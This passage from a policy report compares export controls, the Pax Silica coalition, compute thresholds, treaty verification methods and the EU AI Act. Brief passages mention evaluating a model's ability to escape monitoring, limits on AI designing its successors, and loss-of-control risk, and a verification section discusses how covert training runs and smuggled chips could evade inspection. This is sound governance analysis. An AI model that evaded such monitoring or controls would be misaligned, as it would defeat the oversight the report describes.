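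Japan put licence requirements on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch did the same that September for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Neither government named China in its rules. Dutch ministers had said they would not simply copy the American measures, and they presented their own as a judgment about Dutch security. Both governments had commercial reasons to hold back, and Japanese officials also had to worry about Chinese retaliation against carmakers that need Chinese minerals.

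The United States kept up the pressure in October 2023 by claiming authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts, but it exempted countries that controlled the machines themselves. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing decisions for two such models from the United States, although Dutch companies gained little freedom from the change. In December 2024 the United States used the same approach for a wider range of equipment, with exemptions for the Netherlands, Japan and other partners. Servicing was harder to settle, because ASML's customers in China need spare parts and engineers for machines they already own.

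The alignment changed what the two governments allowed, but the record does not show the same for many of the medical principles. The cost to industry is less clear. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2024, because Chinese factories bought as many of the still-permitted machines as they could. The eleven months between the American and Dutch rules gave them more time to do so.

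This part of the case gets grade 3 (common technical standards), since the governments control similar machines by similar measurements. The arrangement includes the United States and deliberately excludes China. The American exemptions also resemble mutual recognition, because Washington accepts a partner's licensing decision in place of its own, but Washington wrote the exemptions itself and can withdraw them. It is hard to say how much of this was cooperation and how much was pressure. The Dutch might have restricted the most advanced machines without pressure, but probably not the older ones.

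### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a wider and looser coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It covers the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and shipping. Sources disagree even on which countries signed at the launch. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories, including Israel. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a report by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, lists six and says that Israel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, was only an observer.

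The coalition then grew quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026 on ITIF's count. The European Commission signed for the whole EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France was among the sceptics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in encouraging European doubts, but Europeans also worry about dependence. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, argues that Europe has less bargaining power than ASML's position should give it because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy.

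Joining was easy because the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits governments to so little. In it, they "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions and "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies. It sets no deadline, spending target or list of goods to control. According to Tao, the Commission confirmed that it is a political statement without legal force. Any firm commitments would have to come from separate deals between the United States and each partner, an arrangement that ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* compares to a hub with spokes.

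On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten signatories, though some reports counted nine: the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

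Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, describes two categories of things to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and production methods that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories promise to cooperate in safeguarding both, to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and to enforce their national protections more strongly. They also propose five working groups:

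- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- security and resilience

The 16 November declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like duties, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), so it changed nothing that day for a company that makes chip equipment in Japan. If a working group later agrees that a certain machine is sensitive, Japan would still have to add it to its own control list. Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the State Department had announced an intention to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A related project would use AI and cryptographic records to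 check cargo in Panama, for up to $50 million, but its official listing showed estimated funding of $0.

Both declarations include the United States but not China, and both get grade 2 (common principles). The second may deserve a higher grade if its shared definitions start to determine what members control.

Five of the ten San Francisco signatories of Pax Silica (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of chips they could buy. Now they are partners. The Gulf states want chips and can offer money and energy in return. This exchange is probably a better basis for cooperation than ranking countries in tiers, though it gives Washington less control over where the chips end up.

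### China's answers

China objected to the San Francisco Declaration the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading" the supply chain. American officials had said at the launch that Pax Silica "is not about isolating others", as LatestLY reported. Neither declaration names China, but the references to overcapacity, dumping and economic coercion are almost certainly about China.

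China has responded by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and military electronics. China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new export controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In October 2025 it announced rules for rare earths that copied the way American controls apply to foreign goods. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, China suspended those rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own controls. China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States.

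China's other response is to make its own chips. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, manufactures them with deep ultraviolet machines. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese officials have nevertheless discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the US government would let them buy. They seem to accept slower progress now in return for a guaranteed market for Chinese suppliers.

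### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Export controls did make computing power scarcer in China. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smuggling is further evidence of scarcity, since buyers wouldn't pay extra for illegal Nvidia chips if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful.

But smugglers have also gotten many chips past the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, that is around a million chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that U.S. House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into one suspected diversion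 through Singapore.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is much less obvious. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and sold legally until BIS changed the limits. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think the United States and China are approaching parity in AI and that China could lead in large language models by 2030. The analysts still give the United States the advantage in the most powerful models.

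Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. The controls may have limited the quality of their best models less than the number of customers they can serve and experiments they can run. Scarcity also gave them an additional reason to find more efficient methods.

### Bargaining power and its price

Defenders of the controls argue that a government can bargain only with something it has withheld. China wants advanced chips and can't yet make enough of them, so the United States and its partners can offer access in return for concessions. On this view, excluding China now could make a better agreement possible later. Some proposed AI treaties rely on the same control over chips.

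Some evidence supports this. When the Trump administration decided to allow H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. At Busan, each side suspended restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the rental rule of November 2026 also came just before Trump was due to meet Xi again. The timing doesn't prove that the rule was a bargaining move, however.

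However, the known bargains secured minerals and a pause in the trade dispute, and none included a Chinese commitment on AI safety. China also has leverage because it can withhold minerals. The leverage from chip controls shrinks as Chinese chips improve, and a chip provides none if China tells its companies not to buy it.

The damage to wider cooperation is harder to measure than either side suggests. China still voted for the vehicle rules and follows the shared medical principles, so the controls haven't ended technical cooperation elsewhere. But the controls have given China a reason to distrust American proposals about compute in particular, and to promote an AI organisation of its own. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips. Countries that agreed to limit large training runs would need to know where those chips are, and a million smuggled chips would make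 that difficult.

Focusing on compute made one kind of cooperation easier. Because so few companies make the essential machines, Washington could achieve a lot by persuading two governments, which would be impossible for software that thousands of firms can write. But the same concentration also makes exclusion work and gives the partners a reason to keep the group small. Compute-focused policy is unusually well suited to excluding a country, though other policies can do so too, as the American rule on connected vehicles did with China in a single sector.

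## Compute thresholds in national laws and proposed treaties

Unlike an export control, a compute threshold needs the consent of every country it covers, but it gives governments something simple to agree on. The EU, South Korea and California could all write the same number into their laws even if they never agree on what makes a model dangerous.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and South Korea have since put the same threshold into law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a set of proposals for governing advanced AI, already called 10^26 FLOP a standard, although the EU had chosen a threshold of 10^25.

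### One model under five sets of rules

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the European market as a whole. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

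South Korea's compute-threshold rules apply only to systems that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, use the most advanced technology, and have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A system trained with less compute is not covered, however dangerous it is, and neither is a system above the threshold that fails either of the other two conditions.

California's SB 53 leaves the least to judgment. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year form a separate "large" class.

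GCSP reports compute thresholds in two other, less settled texts. A guidance framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a special tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, though a single commentary is thin evidence for that figure. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has a comparable threshold.

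Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and sells it in all these places.

| Rules | Training compute | Status of the 3×10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | Not covered by the compute-based track |
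| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| China's TC260 framework (guidance) | Near 10^26 FLOP | Probably outside the special tier |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Comparable to 10^26 FLOP | Probably not covered |

The company would have to deal with the Commission, but SB 53 would not apply to it unless it had also trained a model large enough to be covered. If the company later spent another 8×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1×10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model in California. The model would also meet the first of South Korea's three conditions, but officials there would still have to consider the other two.

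A shared compute threshold would not make the laws equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison showing that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. Laws can also put duties on different companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 covers only developers, while an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also covered firms that supply computing power.

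The choice of threshold also affects which countries have companies that it would burden. The mapping study uses 10^26 to identify jurisdictions with no frontier developer, and its compute estimates place both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that line. A government with no developer above the line can adopt 10^26 without burdening any domestic company. That makes the figure easy to spread, but the country whose consent matters most has developers above the line.

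All of this is convergence, so this report does not grade it. California comes closest to deliberate alignment, though it can act without an agreement with anyone. By January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. It must also match any federal definition that suits the law's purpose.

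### Counting the operations

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them run for 87 days (about 7.5 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they do 10^4 × 7.5×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3×10^25 FLOP.

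The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the values that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 5×10^11 × 10^13, which is again 3×10^25. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

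A developer knows all these quantities, but outsiders usually have to guess some of them. Our World in Data, which publishes figures from the research group Epoch AI, notes that about half of Epoch's notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Outside estimates can also be quite inaccurate. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, had estimated the compute for the American developer Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, Nesov concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26.

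Negotiators would also have to define what counts as an operation. Chips can do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation is less precise. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch does not adjust for this. SB 53's definition doesn't either, but the performance score in American export controls does. If every operation counted equally, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could cross a threshold sooner without building a more capable model.

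### Why a fixed number ages

Thresholds go out of date in two opposite ways. The first is that developers keep using more compute. According to Our World in Data, the compute used for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes about 19 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the European and Californian thresholds. Belfield gives 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. The highest estimate in Epoch's data is now about 9.4×10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or 47 times as much. Unless it is changed, a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models will eventually cover many ordinary ones.

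Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency triples each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need about 3.3×10^25 next year and 1.1×10^25 the year after. By then it would be far below the Californian threshold and barely above the European one, although it would have the same capabilities, including the dangerous ones.

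A regulator can't fix both problems by changing the threshold, because raising it exempts more ordinary models but also more of the efficient ones. Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would keep applying to only a few systems. California's legislators, however, accepted in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

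### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest evidence so far that the second problem already exists. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models weren't below the threshold merely because the company left that compute out.

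Nesov suspects that Anthropic's strongest models are exceptions and used more compute. Even so, Anthropic, a company at the frontier, has released models that California's definition of a frontier model does not cover. An international agreement with the same threshold would not cover those models either.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the company's proposal for a lower compute threshold. Anthropic described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to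 affect it more than most of them. That makes the recommendation more credible, though only Anthropic can check the comparison with its own figures. If American lawmakers adopted 10^25, their threshold would match Europe's.

Others would measure something closer to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. It does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more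 reinforcement learning, which brings other safety problems.

Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with assessments of its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI development done by AI. California officials are considering a similar approach. Their November recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. In Congress, Trahan's updated draft of the FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for the same practice, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

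These measures probably track danger better than a compute count does, but they are harder to negotiate. Governments can compare thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 directly, but to compare two tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, they would have to agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use and who runs the test. A reasonable compromise is to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models to examine, and tests to decide what happens to them.

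### Treaties built on compute

The Strategic Foresight Group, which proposed the compact on extreme risks, would set its international threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. GCSP adds that a covered model would also have to show abilities well beyond earlier ones, and that governments would review the range as algorithms improved.

The band looks too high. Its upper end, 10^27, would exclude every model with a public compute estimate, even GPT-6 Astra, which falls just short. Its lower end would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Requiring exceptional abilities as well would reduce the number of covered models further. The EU's approach seems better because it starts at a lower threshold and lets the provider of a harmless model seek an exemption.

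Belfield's plan goes much further than a shared definition. Governments would first build up their own rules, such as requirements for advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments and perhaps prior approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would then help countries share the benefits of AI and check that national regulators were doing their job. A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries by barring imports of the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified.

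Such a regime would reach grade 5 (binding duties with verification) if states adopted it. The incentive to join is unusually strong for a treaty because many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods that Belfield uses for comparison have 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the agreement would build on American export controls, and China has already responded to those by developing its own chips. If China no longer needed imported chips, it would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

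Belfield also assumes that compute will continue to drive progress, and accepts that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt on that assumption.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published a draft treaty under which countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, which California doesn't regulate as a frontier model, would be at 30 times the treaty's limit for training runs.

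The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise developers could achieve more and more under the same cap. This protects the cap but makes the treaty much more intrusive, since inspectors would have to monitor scientists' research as well as the use of chips. Another proposal, Plan A, would instead make algorithmic advances public and monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). That works only while small, unmonitored groups of chips remain too weak to be dangerous, and backslashN fears that this period may already be ending.

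### Checking a limit

If the United States and China agreed to notify each other before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, officials could check compliance by combining tools described by Belfield and by Sastry and colleagues.

1. **Count the chips.** Manufacturers give every advanced chip a unique identity, and an international registry records each sale. Auditors trace a random sample to see whether the chips are where the registry places them.
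2. **Declare the data centres.** Each government lists its large sites and the number of chips in them, and cloud companies report large jobs. Officials compare the totals with the registry. If it shows 1 million chips in a country and the declarations account for 950,000, someone has to explain the other 50,000.
3. **Inspect the sites.** Inspectors check serial numbers and look for tampering. They don't have to examine everything. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, a random check of 100 has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.
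4. **Monitor the work.** An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared run can't answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use without seeing the data. Later chips could have secure components that report their location or record their work.

The first three steps use familiar methods of accounting and inspection. The fourth is less certain, because Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some compute-based measures still need fundamental research. But it is hard to leave out, because 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A company could therefore start and finish a forbidden run between two annual inspections without moving any chips.

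A country could also use hidden chips for a secret training run. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, drawing about 12 megawatts with cooling. To rule out a secret run of that size in a country with a million advanced chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them. An estimated one million restricted chips have already been smuggled into China, 125 times as many as such a run would need. A registry of new sales would not include those chips unless China declared them.

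### Whether training looks like other computing

Inspectors could check for training runs from inside data centres, much as nuclear inspectors go inside nuclear sites. Koonin, who is sceptical of development treaties, is right that a training run looks from outside like any other large computing job, but usage reports and challenges to chips provide information that photographs can't. Inspectors could also look for thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, which large training runs require. A chatbot can serve its customers from many small groups of chips that hardly communicate. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on connections between chips as one possible way to enforce a cap. A data centre under such a limit could still run a chatbot but would be poorly suited to training a large model.

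Reinforcement learning weakens this reply. Much of its computing consists of a model producing answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like serving customers. If developers do more of their training this way, network traffic will reveal less about it, and slow connections will hinder it less.

Koonin also points out that anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. This matters a great deal for rules about who may have a model, but less for a limit on training, because copying an existing model doesn't give its owner a more advanced one. The owner could train the copy further, though, probably at much lower cost than starting again, which is a good reason for the separate limit on further training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

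Political resistance to inspection may be a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could leak sensitive strategic and commercial information. The same data centre might serve a bank, a drug company and an air force. A government that fears spies more than a rival's secret training run would probably refuse to let inspectors in, even if the inspection methods worked perfectly.

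Koonin's objection also becomes stronger as training runs shrink, since the largest sites are the easiest to find. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagree about how serious this is. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If a model took 3×10^26 FLOP and new methods made training three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Another participant, 2001zhaozhao, thinks that easier covert projects would shorten the pause that Plan A could achieve. Both could be right, since a compute limit could work for a few years and then fail. If efficiency did triple every year, the secret run that takes 8,000 chips today would take about 900 in two years, drawing around 1.3 megawatts, less than many factories use.

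## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty

Horizontal laws, of which the EU AI Act is the best known, mostly regulate AI products once they are being sold. A company can't easily hide a product at that stage, whereas a secret training run might escape a compute treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member countries, has also written the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. The Act and the Convention define AI in nearly the same words, taken from the OECD, but impose very different obligations.

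### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. For example, a Texas company that sells a program for ranking job applicants to an employer in Lyon has to comply. Running the program in Texas and sending only the rankings to France doesn't exempt the company, because the Act also covers foreign systems if customers use their output in the EU. Fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

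The company's duties depend on what the program does.

| Tier | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions (with exceptions) | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, credit scoring, some medical devices | The provider manages risks, uses suitable data, keeps records, allows human oversight and assesses the system before sale |
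| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no specific duties |

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation. If a model poses systemic risk, which the EU presumes above its compute threshold, the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

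### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or what counts as reducing a risk. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that fills in some of this detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that follows the safety and security chapter sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, tests each model against those levels and reports to the Commission. It has to consider much the same four dangers that ICT4Peace lists, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones.

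OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral had signed the code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

Meta has the same legal duties under the Act despite refusing to sign the code, but it has to persuade the Commission in some other way that it meets them. The code is an arrangement between a regulator and companies, so it isn't cooperation between states in this report's sense. But it shows that American developers will accept detailed European safety rules even while their own government complains about European regulation.

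### The delay of 2026

The EU then postponed a large part of the law through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

The start date for standalone systems such as the applicant-ranking program moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the dates moved partly because companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could turn the legal requirements into working procedures. The amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence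 adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Some of the changes tightened the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus added new prohibited categories and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement. It also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which helps companies check whether a system treats, say, women and men differently.

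### How much was American pressure?

The American government had been criticising European technology law since early 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance called it "excessive", as Worldcrunch reported. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

There is little evidence that the EU gave in to American pressure. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus a few days before Lutnick's remarks, and most American trade threats were about digital taxes and rules for online platforms. Europeans also had their own reasons to want a delay. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, and the missing standards made it hard to comply.

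The content of the Omnibus also doesn't fit very well with the view that it resulted from American pressure. The delay helps European banks, employers and manufacturers at least as much as American firms. The US government would probably have started with the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers, but those duties stayed in place and their supervisor gained power.

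Pressure could still have the less visible effect of making the Commission reluctant to fine an American company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The Commission has had the power to fine them for only four months, too short a time to judge.

### Whether companies carry EU rules abroad

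In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread without any treaty. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one global product is cheaper than several, or other governments may copy the rules.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the usual example of the first. Once companies had rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, they had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is different because the expensive part, the model, can stay the same everywhere while the company varies the paperwork around it. The Texan company could give its customer in Lyon a full risk assessment and its customer in Houston a short user guide for the same program, and American job applicants would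 gain nothing from the European law.

Iradukunda (2025), cited in the same review, replies that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. If a developer removes dangerous virology papers from its training data, the model is less capable in virology wherever it is used. Training a second, unfiltered version for the rest of the world would be expensive, so the European standard becomes the global one, at least for companies that have signed the code.

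The two arguments are mostly about different parts of the Act. Christoph's is persuasive for high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, and it makes an exception for frontier models if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. Iradukunda's is persuasive for measures taken during training. But developers can also reduce risks after training, for example with a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and they could switch that filter off outside Europe. How much of the code spreads therefore depends on which measures developers choose, and the code gives them a fair amount of choice.

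Similar behaviour also doesn't prove European influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and the code's drafters borrowed from such practices. Companies can also keep products out of the EU, as Meta did with some models in 2024. It blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main worry then was data protection.

### What other governments copied

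Governments have copied the sorting of uses by risk more readily than the rules for models.

| Country | Similar to the EU Act | Different |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea (law) | Extra duties for sensitive uses, labels on AI-generated content, local representatives for large foreign companies | No list of banned uses, much smaller fines |
| Vietnam (law) | Risk levels, with checks on high-risk systems | More emphasis on building a national industry |
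| Brazil (bill, approved by the Senate in December 2024) | Banned uses and a high-risk list | Payment for copyright holders whose work trains models |

None of the non-EU jurisdictions in the mapping study makes model developers legally responsible for evaluating their models. This may be because a country without a frontier developer can supervise the hospitals and banks that use AI on its territory, but would struggle to make a company in San Francisco run safety tests.

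Unlike the EU's law, Japan's 2025 law has no risk tiers and no fines. Canada's bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed when Parliament closed its session in January 2025. The EU's delay probably makes its law less attractive as a model, since a government that copied the high-risk rules now would be copying rules the EU hasn't yet applied.

This copying is convergence, so it gets no grade. But among the EU's 27 members, the Act gets grade 5 (binding duties with verification), which is provisional until the high-risk rules apply. The members accept the same legal duties, and the Commission can examine models and take a government to court for failing to enforce the law. Neither the United States nor China takes part.

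This is the deepest cooperation on the scale, and it comes from a horizontal law, which is a problem for the claim that sector rules lead to deeper cooperation. But the EU had a common market, a parliament and a court long before it had an AI law. Countries without those institutions couldn't get the same result by agreeing on an equally broad text. The Act does let bodies in non-EU countries assess high-risk systems if those countries have an agreement with the EU, which could lead to a limited form of mutual recognition.

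### A treaty about human rights

The AI Act works largely as product safety law, while the Framework Convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any country can apply to join the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), eleven non-members took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Mexico. China, India and Russia did not take part.

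The drafters chose a general text from the start. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to a 2020 feasibility study, where a framework convention was preferred to an ordinary one because it was too early for detailed duties, states would be more willing to commit to a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

Suppose a city's welfare office uses a program to flag possible benefit fraud. If the program significantly affects someone's rights, that person should be able to get relevant information about it and challenge the result. The government also has to assess and respond to such risks, but it may not need to change anything, because the treaty requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe explains that existing laws or non-binding guidance can be enough. No provision is meant to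 create new human rights.

### How the negotiators narrowed it

Early drafts of the treaty applied to private companies as well as public bodies, and they gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision and access to the relevant records. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights disappeared in July 2023.

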